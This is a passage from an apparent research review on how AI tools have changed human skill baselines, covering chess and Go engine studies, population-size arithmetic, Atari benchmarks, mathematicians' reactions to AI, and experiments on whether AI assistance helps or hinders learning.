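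For juniors, the model put the jump at 1999, with nearly all the estimates between 1998 and 2000. The top players had no significant jump in accuracy. Their share of engine-matching moves jumped at about 1986, the start of the data, but this probably isn't a real event. The model assumes a flat line before the jump, so a series that rises for most of the period can push the estimated jump to the beginning. Seniors jumped in the mid-2010s, before neural-network engines were available. Their early averages rest on only a couple of hundred moves, and Bilalić and colleagues suspect that the jump may just reflect better data.

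The paper contradicts itself on its main point. Its background section says the best players "markedly improved their performance at two points in history", the late 1990s and the late 2010s. The results instead support the abstract, which reports no distinct periods of rapid improvement, except among juniors in the late 1990s, and no significant effect of neural-network engines on the best players.

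If anything, play got worse after those engines arrived. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021 for top players and especially for juniors, who by then were playing less accurately than the over-65s. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time limits and the pandemic, which moved tournaments online, could be responsible. The late 2010s are therefore a poor test, because Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network engine, came out in 2018 and the study covers only two fairly normal years and two abnormal ones after that. An average can also hide individual gains. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) cites one player who learned a great deal from neural-network engines and thought some others had used them wrongly.

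### World champions and child grandmasters

In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared 1.6 million moves, played by world champions and their opponents from 1890 to 2014, with a chess engine's choices. According to a summary by the science news service Scimex, play improved throughout the 20th century and most steeply in the 1990s, with the largest gains among players under 20.

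They estimate that the share of moves that matched the engine's rose by more than 8% from 1995 to 2010, far more than the 2% rise among the top twenty. Bilalić and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrow sample, which includes only world champions and their opponents. If champions came to play fewer weak opponents over the years, the average would rise even if nobody improved. The 2% is therefore a better guide to elite play as a whole, although the players in the top twenty also change every year.

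Strittmatter and colleagues also found that players have been reaching a high standard at younger ages. Each new birth cohort was better when young, rather than players of all ages improving in the same years. In Go, by contrast, established professionals changed how they played within a few years. The pattern in chess suggests that whatever happened in the 1990s worked mainly through how children learned the game.

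The record for the youngest grandmaster, the highest title in chess, supports the same conclusion. Bobby Fischer set it in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and it stood until Judit Polgar beat it by about two months in 1991. By 2002 it had fallen by nearly three more years, to 12 years and 7 months. It has since fallen by only about three months, to Abhimanyu Mishra's current record of 12 years and 4 months, although engines have become much stronger.

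That may change soon. ChessBase's *Second GM norm puts 11-year-old Shogdzhiev on course for historic achievement* (2026) reports that Roman Shogdzhiev needs one more qualifying tournament result and has eight months to get it. Either way, a record depends on one exceptional child, and there is a limit to how young a child can earn the title. ChessBase's *Bodhana* (2026) reports that Polgar's other age record, as the youngest female International Master (the title below grandmaster), lasted 38 years until 11-year-old Bodhana Sivanandan broke it in October 2026. Its long survival does not show that girls learned nothing from computers in those years.

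### Engines, databases and the internet

Some improvement would probably have happened without any of these tools. In *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning*, Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues (2013) examined more than 70,000 high-level games from over 150 years. They found that White's average advantage from moving first had grown over time, which they interpret as learning by the whole playing population. Professionals also play many more games now than professionals did a century ago, according to Medical Xpress's (2020) account of the world-champion study.

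Databases, engines and online play may all have helped make the 1990s different. By the end of that decade, a teenager preparing for a tournament could download an opponent's recent games, search a database for a weak spot, use an engine to check an idea for exploiting it and try that idea against a stranger online. The three tools reached the same people within a few years and work best together, so the yearly averages can't separate their effects.

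The earlier finding about chess computers explains a little of the timing. If a machine mainly helps players it can beat, engines should have helped juniors before they helped the elite, because the top juniors were rated about 200 points lower. That fits the jump in 1999 but fits the top players less well. Their accuracy started rising in the mid-to-late 1990s, while engines, on the rating list that Bilalić and colleagues use, caught up with the best humans between 2002 and 2006. Databases and the internet probably account for some of that early rise. Engines could have contributed too, since a program can point out a missed tactic years before it can beat a world champion.

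Bilalić and colleagues admit that their evidence for the effect of engines in the 1990s is largely circumstantial. They would like a natural experiment such as the one with Korean conscripts in Go.

### Draws among ordinary tournament players

Neural-network engines offer a cleaner comparison in one respect, because chess players already had the internet and databases when those engines appeared. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) studies their effect using 3.9 million tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. The key release was Stockfish 12 in September 2020, which was free, ran on an ordinary laptop and used a neural network to evaluate positions. Engines were already far stronger than people, but players sometimes doubted the engines' evaluations of slow, strategic positions. Ben-Moshe and Genesove argue that the new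 version removed most of that doubt, so players could spend their time understanding a recommended move instead of questioning it.

Ratings stay the same if everybody improves equally, so the study used draws instead. Stronger players draw more often. Before the pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew 27% of their games, and two rated 2300 drew 40%. If players at every level improve, the draw rate should rise. It rose from about 24% before the pandemic to about 28% afterwards, while the distribution of ratings barely moved. The rise was also about four percentage points when the same two players met again with the same colours.

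Ben-Moshe and Genesove then worked out which pre-pandemic rating best matches the results of each post-pandemic rating *R*. Their estimate is

559.9 + 0.792*R*.

A player rated 2000 after the pandemic therefore got results like those of a 2144 player before it, a gain of 144 points. The gain was 206 points for players rated 1700 and 82 for those rated 2300. Weaker players appear to have improved the most, as they did with the first chess computers.

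The pandemic makes it hard to credit the engine. The comparison leaves out March 2020 to August 2021, when there were few tournaments and many people had time to study or play online. A player who improved at home would have returned with a rating that was too low, and two such players would draw more often than their ratings predicted. Draws can also increase because both players have memorised the same safe openings, and the data don't include the moves needed to check this. The draw rate also hardly changed between 2018 and early 2020, although Leela Chess Zero was already free, which counts against the engine explanation. Players probably did become stronger relative to their ratings, but Stockfish 12 is only one possible reason.

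### Why chess looks different from Go

Go players had no useful machine teacher until 2017, when they suddenly got one that was better than any of them. Chess engines improved more gradually, and players could use them at every stage. *PAWN* (2026) rates the first version of Stockfish at about 2747, within the range of strong grandmasters, and the latest at 3692. Players who learn from gradually improving engines should improve gradually too, and a change-point analysis is badly suited to detecting that. The lack of a jump among top players is therefore weak evidence that engines didn't help them.

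By the time neural-network engines appeared, top chess players had been studying with superhuman programs for over a decade. It is unclear how much stronger the new engines were. Bilalić and colleagues put the improvement at less than 30 rating points, while Ben-Moshe and Genesove give about 130 for Stockfish 12 over the previous version, which could already beat any human player.

Elite chess players may also have had less left to learn. Some average 97% accuracy over a year, which leaves three points of possible improvement. This ceiling explanation fits the draw data surprisingly well. If the line that Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated continued to higher ratings, the gain would shrink to zero at about 2690, close to the level of the world's elite. But their estimates only cover games where the two players' average rating was between 1700 and 2300, so this extends the line by almost 400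 points and shouldn't be given much weight.

The ceiling may reflect the accuracy score more than the players' ability. Several moves often keep a position level, so a player can choose any of them and lose little or nothing. The best humans still make enough errors to be rated about 700 points below Stockfish, so in principle they have plenty left to learn. Top Go professionals improved even though they were already among the best, but they had more to gain than chess players because human opening theory in Go was further from the engines' play.

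The most important difference between the Go and chess studies may be which moves they scored. The Go studies mostly score the opening, where they found the improvement. The chess studies leave out most of the opening to avoid scoring memorised moves. Bilalić and colleagues drop the first ten moves, Gaessler and Piezunka start at White's twelfth move, and Strittmatter and colleagues exclude well-known "book" moves, as Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) explains. So the chess studies measure improvement mainly in the part of the game where Go players hardly improved either.

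Chess and Go may therefore be more alike than the headline results suggest. Top chess players could have learned a lot about openings from neural-network engines without any of these studies detecting it. Bilalić and colleagues propose measuring when chess players first leave known sequences, as was done for Go. Researchers could also compare elite games from before and after 2018 by how much each opening move reduced the player's winning chances.

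## How much do the best humans improve simply because more people practise?

Having more people practise a skill improves the best performers only modestly by itself. If ten times as many people practise, and the newcomers are as able as the existing group, the best score should rise by about half a *standard deviation*, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A larger community also finds better techniques and passes them on, which can matter far more. Researchers can roughly calculate the effect of numbers, but they have to judge the effect of shared technique from experiments and case histories.

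### The best of *N* players

If a game's ratings follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 300, about 16% of players rate above 1800, 2.3% above 2100, and only 6 in 100,000 above 2655. With 10,000 players, the chance that nobody rates above 2655 is 0.99994 to the power of 10,000, or about 55%. With 100,000 players, it is 0.3%. The best player in the larger group is very likely to be stronger, even though no individual has improved.

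More generally, if *F*(*x*) is the share of players rated below *x*, the chance that the best of *N* players rates below *x* is *F*(*x*)^*N*. The average outcome is the *expected maximum*. It has no simple exact formula for a normal distribution, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for groups of up to 100 million:

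average + standard deviation × (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)^4.

They also estimate how much the best score varies by luck from one group of the same size to another. For the imaginary game, the results are:

| Players | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best rating | Standard deviation of the best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2655 | 91 |
| 100,000 | 4.39 | 2820 | 81 |
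| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2960 | 74 |

Increasing the number of players from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about 160 points to the best player's rating, and the next tenfold increase adds about 140. Doubling the number from 10,000 adds only about 50, which is less than the difference made by chance when one generation has a Magnus Carlsen and the next does not. Chess would need about two billion players to produce one rated 700 points above the best of 10,000, a gap roughly equal to Stockfish's lead over Carlsen.

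Real ratings don't follow the bell curve this closely. Chassy (2023), in *Gender Differences*, analysed 140,367 active players on the international chess federation's list for October 2019. Their ratings averaged 1668, with a standard deviation of 365. With those figures, the formula predicts that the best player would be rated about 3300, more than 400 points above the highest rating ever reached. The list includes many children and beginners, whose low ratings probably increase the standard deviation without making very strong players more common.

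Restricting the calculation to strong players improves it, but not enough to make it reliable at the very top. Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, fitted a curve to the 15,424 active players rated 2100 or higher in January 2026. Above that threshold, the number of players falls off more slowly than in the upper half of a bell curve. Hjort calls the fit excellent, which is true for most of these players, but the curve for men predicts about a dozen players rated above Carlsen's 2840, and there are none. The expected-maximum calculation is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much extra players raise the top rating.

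It also assumes that newcomers are a random sample of the same population. But the most gifted and enthusiastic people tend to find a game early, and a boom brings in casual players. Suppose the imaginary game grows from 10,000 players to 100,000, but the 90,000 newcomers average 1200 instead of 1500. The expected best rating then rises by less than ten points instead of 160. Some of those newcomers will improve with practice, so the full effect of a boom on the best players may take ten years or more to appear.

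Elo ratings are relative, so the extra 160 points might never appear on a rating list, though a measure such as decision quality could show the improvement.

### Testing the arithmetic on men and women in chess

Far more men than women play competitive chess, and the best men have much higher ratings than the best women. Even if both groups had the same distribution of skill, the difference in numbers would produce a gap at the top. The size of the gap is therefore a test of how much the number of players matters, which researchers have argued about for thirty years.

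In *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, Charness and Gerchak (1996) proposed as a rule of thumb that the best performance rises by about 0.7 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in group size. They found that the rule closely matched the observed differences in chess between men and women and between countries. The rule is about right when a group grows from 100 to 1,000, but it overestimates the increase for large groups. When a group grows from 10,000 to 100,000, the exact increase is 0.54 standard deviations.

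Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2009), in *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?*, tested this idea on the German federation's list of about 113,000 men and 7,000 women. They paired the best man with the best woman, the second-best with the second-best, and so on down to the hundredth pair. The men were ahead by an average of 353 rating points. If ratings for both sexes followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the difference in group size alone would produce a gap of 341 points, or about 96% of the actual gap. Individual pairs fit the prediction less closely. The top three women did considerably better than predicted, while the men had a small advantage from the third pair to the seventy-third (Yong, 2008, *Why are there so few female chess grandmasters?*).

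The 96% figure depends on the normal curve being right in its far tail, where it is least reliable. In a criticism published in 2010, Michael Knapp avoided the curve. He ranked all the players by rating, worked out which places the women would occupy if sex were unrelated to rank, and compared those places with their real ones. On the same German data, group size explained only 67% of the gap. *A Spatial Analysis of Sex Differences in Chess Expertise* (Blanch and Comas, 2023) gives figures from this method for 24 countries. The average was 73%, ranging from 53% in Russia to 88% in Slovakia. Chassy's worldwide sample also gave 73%.

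In *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2*, the grandmaster and economist David Smerdon objects that ranks discard information. Carlsen was then 70 points ahead of the world number two, who was one point ahead of the number three, yet each gap counts as one rank. This objection is less relevant to the later studies, because they convert the expected ranks back into ratings before calculating the percentage. Smerdon's stronger objection is that the international list deals poorly with players who drop out. However, Knapp's 67% came from the German list, and Chassy excluded inactive players.

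The top 100 players also make up a different share of all players in each country. Georgia had only 200 women on the list that Blanch and Comas used, so their "top 100" is the better half of Georgian women players, while in Russia it is the top 4%. Comparisons across countries therefore mix the best players with fairly average ones. The active women in Chassy's sample were also younger than the men, averaging 20 years old compared with 31, and Chassy found that the gap in average rating closed around the ages at which players peak. Some of the gap that group size doesn't explain may therefore be due to a difference in years of practice.

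Hjort offers another explanation, which is that the spread of skill matters more than numbers. Among players above 2100, men's ratings had a standard deviation of 120 and women's 98. A small difference in spread can offset a large difference in population. Take two countries with the same average on some score, but with standard deviations of 15 and 16. If the more varied country has a million people, the other needs between five and six million to expect an equally good best performer. (Hjort says it needs only 15% more people, but by Hjort's own formula it is the logarithm of the population that has to grow by about that much.)

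The studies disagree about men and women, but they agree that group size accounts for most of the gap between two groups when one is at least ten times larger than the other. The number of people who practise a skill rarely changes that much over a few years. Hjort's point about spread may matter more for the human baseline. If powerful training tools mainly help the most dedicated players, the best humans could improve considerably even if the average and the number of players change little.

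### Discovering and passing on technique

A better technique can raise the performance of everyone who copies it. In the imaginary game, a technique that adds 160 points to each player's rating would raise the best rating as much as a tenfold increase in players would, and it could spread in months. Larger communities should have an advantage because they contain more potential inventors and are less likely to lose a skill when a few experts leave.

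Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a computer game in which players built simple arrowheads and complicated fishing nets. At the start, everyone saw how to make both. The players then worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could copy designs from others in their group. In larger groups, designs deteriorated less and improved more often, and the group was more likely to retain both skills.

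*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a 2014 experiment in which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers. Participants formed chains of ten generations, each of which learned from the one before. In some chains one newcomer learned from one predecessor, while in others five newcomers learned from five. On an image-editing task that began with novices, performance improved steadily over the generations with five teachers but did not improve with one. A second task, tying complicated knots, began with trained experts. Skill declined in both kinds of chain, but faster with one teacher. By the last generation, everyone in the five-teacher chains outperformed everyone in the one-teacher chains on both tasks.

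These experiments support the idea that people learn more when they can compare several sources, at least over short periods and on unfamiliar tasks. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a community grows from 100,000 people to a million, because nobody can watch that many people, and a learner who already has access to the best five teachers may gain little from the rest. Other research is more mixed. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* notes that some laboratory evidence points the opposite way. Outside the laboratory, researchers have compared the size of traditional societies with the number of tools they use, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* lists about as many conflicting findings as supporting ones.

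How people are connected may matter as much as how many of them there are. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports another computer-based experiment, in which groups produced more complex virtual objects than any isolated individual could in the same time. Large populations that were only partly connected did best, probably because separate groups explore different ideas before combining them, whereas a fully connected group can settle on one good idea too early. Go players may now be closer to fully connected, which would fit the recent fall in variety that Beheim found in Go openings.

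Classic Tetris shows how much technique can raise a record. In the 1989 Nintendo version, blocks reach their top speed at level 29, where they drop the full height of the screen in a third of a second. Holding down the button moves a block sideways too slowly to reach the edge in time, so for years players treated level 29 as the end of the game. Around 2011 Thor Aackerlund got to level 30 by tapping the button rapidly with a tensed thumb. Few could do this, and players who held the button down continued to win most tournaments. But in 2018 Joseph Saelee, a 16-year-old who tapped, beat Jonas Neubauer, who had won seven of the first eight world championships.

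Players then found a faster and less tiring method. They rested a thumb on the button and drummed the fingers of the other hand on the back of the controller, so that each finger pushed the button up against the thumb. Newcomers learned the method from videos and live streams. In December 2023 Willis Gibson, aged 13, used it to reach level 157, where the game crashed.

The number of serious Tetris players grew over the same period, so some of the progress came from a larger supply of talented teenagers. But more players using the old method would still have been stuck near level 29, because the button moved the block too slowly. Players got past that level by changing how they held the controller, which they didn't need a machine to teach them. Sudden human improvement therefore isn't always due to AI, although the case for crediting the engines is stronger in Go.

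### Atari and the two-hour tester

Atari games are the clearest case of a claim about AI that depended on how much the humans had practised. In 2015 DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned dozens of these games from the screen image alone. The researchers compared its scores with those of one professional games tester, who had practised each game for about two hours. On their scale, random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. Later researchers adopted the same scale and often called programs that scored above 100% superhuman.

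Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's score with the human world record, which they found for 58 of the 61 games they studied. On the old scale, where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, the median record was 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200%, comfortably above the tester but far below the best humans.

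Toromanoff and colleagues then trained an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, and rescaled the scores so that 100% meant equalling the record. They also removed the usual 30-minute limit on the length of a game, because people had set many of the records over several hours. This made the comparison fairer but raised the program's median score only from 2.8% to 3.1%. The program beat the record in 4 of the 58 games.

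The new comparison is also biased, but in favour of humans. The program's score is its average over 100 consecutive games, while a world record is the best game ever submitted. The record is an expected maximum over both players and games, because it selects the best player on their luckiest day. A program whose average equalled the record would be well beyond the best human's average. A typical result from each game's leading players would be a fairer benchmark than either the tester, who makes AI look too good, or the record, which makes it look too bad.

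Programs have improved a great deal since 2019. In 2020, DeepMind's researchers claimed superhuman performance for an agent that beat the tester in all 57 games of the standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputed the claim and supplied human world records for the full set. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) reported that its agent beat the record in 22 games, and a 2023 agent did so in 24. Those figures are a minimum for what AI could do today, because the field has advanced greatly since then. But they show that when AI had already beaten the tester in every game, it had yet to beat the record in most of them, so using the record as the baseline puts the date at which AI overtakes humans years later.

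### Does strong AI enlarge the community or shrink it?

Chess remained popular after a machine beat the world champion. Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and by the end of 2022 the website Chess.com had 100 million registered members, though many of those accounts are inactive. The boom of the early 2020s had more to do with the pandemic, streaming and a television series than with engines. The evidence from Go is less encouraging. AlphaGo's match in 2016 brought the game worldwide attention, but Lee Sedol retired three years later, explaining that even the number one player now faced an opponent that nobody could defeat.

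Machines can also lead people to play each other less without making them lose interest in the game, as apparently happened with the early chess computers. Each person may then practise as much as before while the community loses some of the contact through which techniques spread.

Research mathematics may turn out differently. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. When asked whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months", 69.9% said down. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so the mood may have worsened since.

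The 70% figure counts a respondent whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% the same as one who has decided to quit, so it doesn't measure how many will leave. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and group chats, which probably favoured people with strong feelings about AI. The question doesn't mention AI, although the rest of the survey does. Money may be part of the reason. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) reports that fewer young researchers across the sciences plan academic careers, amid changes in policy on funding and international students.

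Even so, mathematicians have more reason to worry than chess players do. People watch and play chess because they enjoy the contest, and tournaments ban engines to protect it. A university pays a mathematician partly for new theorems, and once an AI has proved a theorem, there is little need for a human to prove it again. One respondent feared that administrators would compare $2,000 of AI use with a $40,000 postdoc and choose the cheaper. Others were losing interest in the work, or disliked leaving most of the proving to AI.

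Commentators disagree about where this leads. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematicians to move towards understanding, judging and explaining results, and want universities to consider talks and discussion as well as papers when hiring. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, the essayist Alberto Romero (2026) sees signs of a dying field in the survey. They could both be partly right, since the profession could shrink and also change its work. Either way, the skill that people practise would change, and a baseline for proving theorems would gradually come to measure something fewer mathematicians spend their time on.

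If the community shrinks, how far the human baseline falls depends mostly on who leaves. In the imaginary game, the expected best rating falls by about 50 points if a random half of 10,000 players quit, and by about 75 if only the best player quits. So losing many average researchers would barely affect the best human performance for a while, but losing a few of the strongest to better-paid work would lower it at once.

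The damage to training could take longer to appear in the best human work, perhaps ten or twenty years. One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed done. The respondent wrote that an AI could now do it easily, but that the project had also led to a mentor for the rest of the PhD. If established mathematicians stop handing out such problems, fewer people will learn the skills that the next generation of experts needs.

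## When does working with AI raise unaided skill, and when does it lower it?

AI tends to raise unaided skill when people attempt a problem first and the AI corrects them afterwards. When it gives them the answer instead, they learn less, sometimes less than people who had no AI. Most of the evidence for this comes from students and from programmers learning something new, and there is much less on experienced professionals. In the best-known case, Polish doctors working on their own found growths in the bowel less often after their clinics introduced AI, but a Norwegian study in 2026 found no lasting loss.

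### Doing better with help and doing better afterwards

A student who scores 90% on homework with a chatbot but 50% on the exam without it has performed well but learned little. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a person achieves during practice with whatever help is available, from learning, which is the change in unaided skill that remains when the person is tested later.

Most data on AI at work can't show whether it raises or lowers unaided skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only how they use the skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are forming new skills, but not on the scale at which people now use AI.

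In a school mathematics experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, AI help raised students' scores during practice but did not improve their scores on a later exam taken without help. The experiment involved about 1,000 high school students, according to Edutopia's *How AI Vaporizes Long-Term Learning* (2025). One group practised with an ordinary chatbot that ran on GPT-4, another with a guarded tutor that ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

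So the tutor more than doubled practice scores but didn't measurably improve what students could do alone, and the students didn't notice. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the chatbot group thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and that the tutor group thought they had done significantly better.

The exam followed soon after the practice, so it gives little evidence of what students remembered months later. The guarded tutor also had the correct solutions in its instructions, while the plain chatbot often got problems wrong, so some of the difference between the two groups may be due to wrong answers rather than to being given answers at all. One of the researchers told PsyPost that they had tested a single tool with fairly basic instructions, so a better tutor might have produced a real gain.

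The chatbot group learned less mathematics than they would have from a textbook, but this was not deskilling, because they did not get worse than they had been. Deskilling lowers a human baseline at once, while poor learning lowers it gradually, as less capable trainees replace the experts who retire. Of the two, experiments on beginners can detect only poor learning.

### From an attempt to a skill

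Suppose a chess player reviews a lost game. The player first picks a move in the critical position, which exposes the misunderstanding that led to the loss. The engine then gives feedback by showing that the move loses a pawn. Next the player needs an explanation at the right level, because a beginner won't understand a twenty-move computer line and a grandmaster already knows not to leave pieces undefended. A week later, a similar position comes up in a game, and the player has to recall the idea without the engine.

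Each step depends on the one before it. A player has to make an attempt before there is a mistake to correct, and needs an explanation to learn more than that one move was bad in one position. Only an unaided test shows whether the lesson stuck. Go professionals began to improve once they could query an engine about their own games, which gave them all of these steps.

An experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested what happens when people can see the answer without trying to find it first. The sample was 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them aged 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. For twelve weeks they played training games against an engine set to their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app alerted the player without revealing the move.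 *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's own description, says that after the player moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed and explained the better move. A randomly chosen half of the players also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

Players without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for players with it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested everyone some weeks later.

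The players knew that relying on the option had a drawback. One remarked that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". But they used it more over time, from about 5 times a game in the first week to 11 times a game, or once every three or four turns, by the twelfth, according to the co-author's account in INSEAD Knowledge, *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*.

They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said the button made training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would cut a 64% gain to about 49%, so lost practice would explain 15 points of the 34-point gap between the groups. Players usually learn less from later games than from earlier ones, so lost practice probably explains even less of the gap, and most of the harm must have come from what players did during the games.

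The harm was concentrated in positions that were hard for the player but within reach. Asking for help with trivial or hopelessly difficult positions made little difference. This is consistent with the steps above, since players should learn most from their own attempts when a position is hard but within reach. But the players chose when to ask for help, so this part of the result doesn't rest on random assignment.

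The experiment's main weakness is that no group trained without AI. Every player had the alerts and a regular coach, so the results show that an answer button roughly halved the improvement, but not how much of the 64% improvement was due to the AI.

### Programmers and a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) did include a group without AI in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without help from AI.

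The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 15% of the total (Shen and Tamkin report 17%). They were not significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the AI. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on the debugging questions. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which is presumably how they learned to debug.

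Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
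| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people sorted themselves into them, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Still, the AI users in the table average about 51%, which puts the group without AI at about 66%. The twelve people in the three better groups averaged 69%, so even the programmers who used AI well learned about as much as those who had none. The same was true of the students with the guarded tutor in mathematics.

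Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz immediately after the tasks and had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which encourages people to take the answer and move on. Longer-term evidence is similar, at least for memory. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests*, describes an experiment in which students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less weeks later. The original paper, *Chat GPT as cognitive crutch*, reports that the students were tested without warning after 45 days.

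Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show how hard it has become to measure unaided skill. In the first, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, explicit warnings lowered this only to about 25%. The researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform where they could record screens.

### Who asks an engine for feedback?

Outside experiments, people choose how much AI help they get, and keen learners choose more. They would probably also improve more without AI, so it is easy to overestimate how much people learn from it. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets help.

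*Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) examined when people choose to get AI feedback on Lichess, a free website where any player can have the chess engine Stockfish review a finished game. The study followed 52,251 people through up to 50 games each against computer opponents, about 400,000 games in all. Players requested a review for 15% of games, and did so more often after a win (21%) than after a loss (11%), although players can usually learn more from a loss. Stronger players were more willing to review their losses.

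In the later version of *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the engine. In the first results, each reviewed loss was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100, and each reviewed win with a fall of the same size. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that feedback on failures helps and feedback on successes hurts. Both effects disappear in the later version, where they try to remove the effect of motivation.

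That conclusion is too strong for the data. Separating the engine's effect from that of motivation requires a variable that changes how much people use reviews but has no other connection to how fast they improve. The study uses two variables for this. The first is whether the player has used the feature before, but players often discover a training tool when they start to take the game seriously, so this variable partly measures motivation. The second, the number of games that other people had reviewed that day, is more convincing but is only weakly related to what any one player does.

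Players also received very little feedback. The average player reviewed 1.2 games, and it typically took less than two months to play 50. Even if the engine caused the entire original 0.05-point gain, a player would need to review 20 losses to gain one point of accuracy, and scores vary by about 6.5 points from game to game. A study like this could easily miss an effect that appears only after hundreds of hours of work, as with Go professionals. It does show convincingly that free access to an excellent teaching tool does little for most people, because they hardly use it.

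It also suggests that people who are already skilled may benefit most. Before any correction for motivation, each review was associated with a gain of 0.037 points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half. With early chess computers, weaker players gained more, but those computers played too poorly to teach strong players anything.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

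All of these learners had something to learn that other humans already knew. Whether a machine can teach the world's top experts something new is a harder question. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess entirely by playing itself.

AlphaZero can't explain its moves, so the researchers looked for concepts in the activity of its neural network. They treated a concept as a direction in that activity that goes with a particular kind of plan, and searched for directions that involve as few of the network's units as possible. They kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained another AI on example positions and tested whether it learned to choose the right moves. They counted a concept as new if they could reconstruct it more accurately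 from AlphaZero's games than from human games. For each remaining concept, they collected positions where it mattered and used them as puzzles.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and its main calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The counts below are calculated from the total number of puzzles each player saw.

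| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

One of the puzzles shows what the grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still stand better. The grandmaster had at first solved none of the four puzzles on this concept, and afterwards solved two out of four.

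Other concepts didn't transfer. On one that involved valuing space on the board above material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first test but missed it in the last. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a more familiar one.

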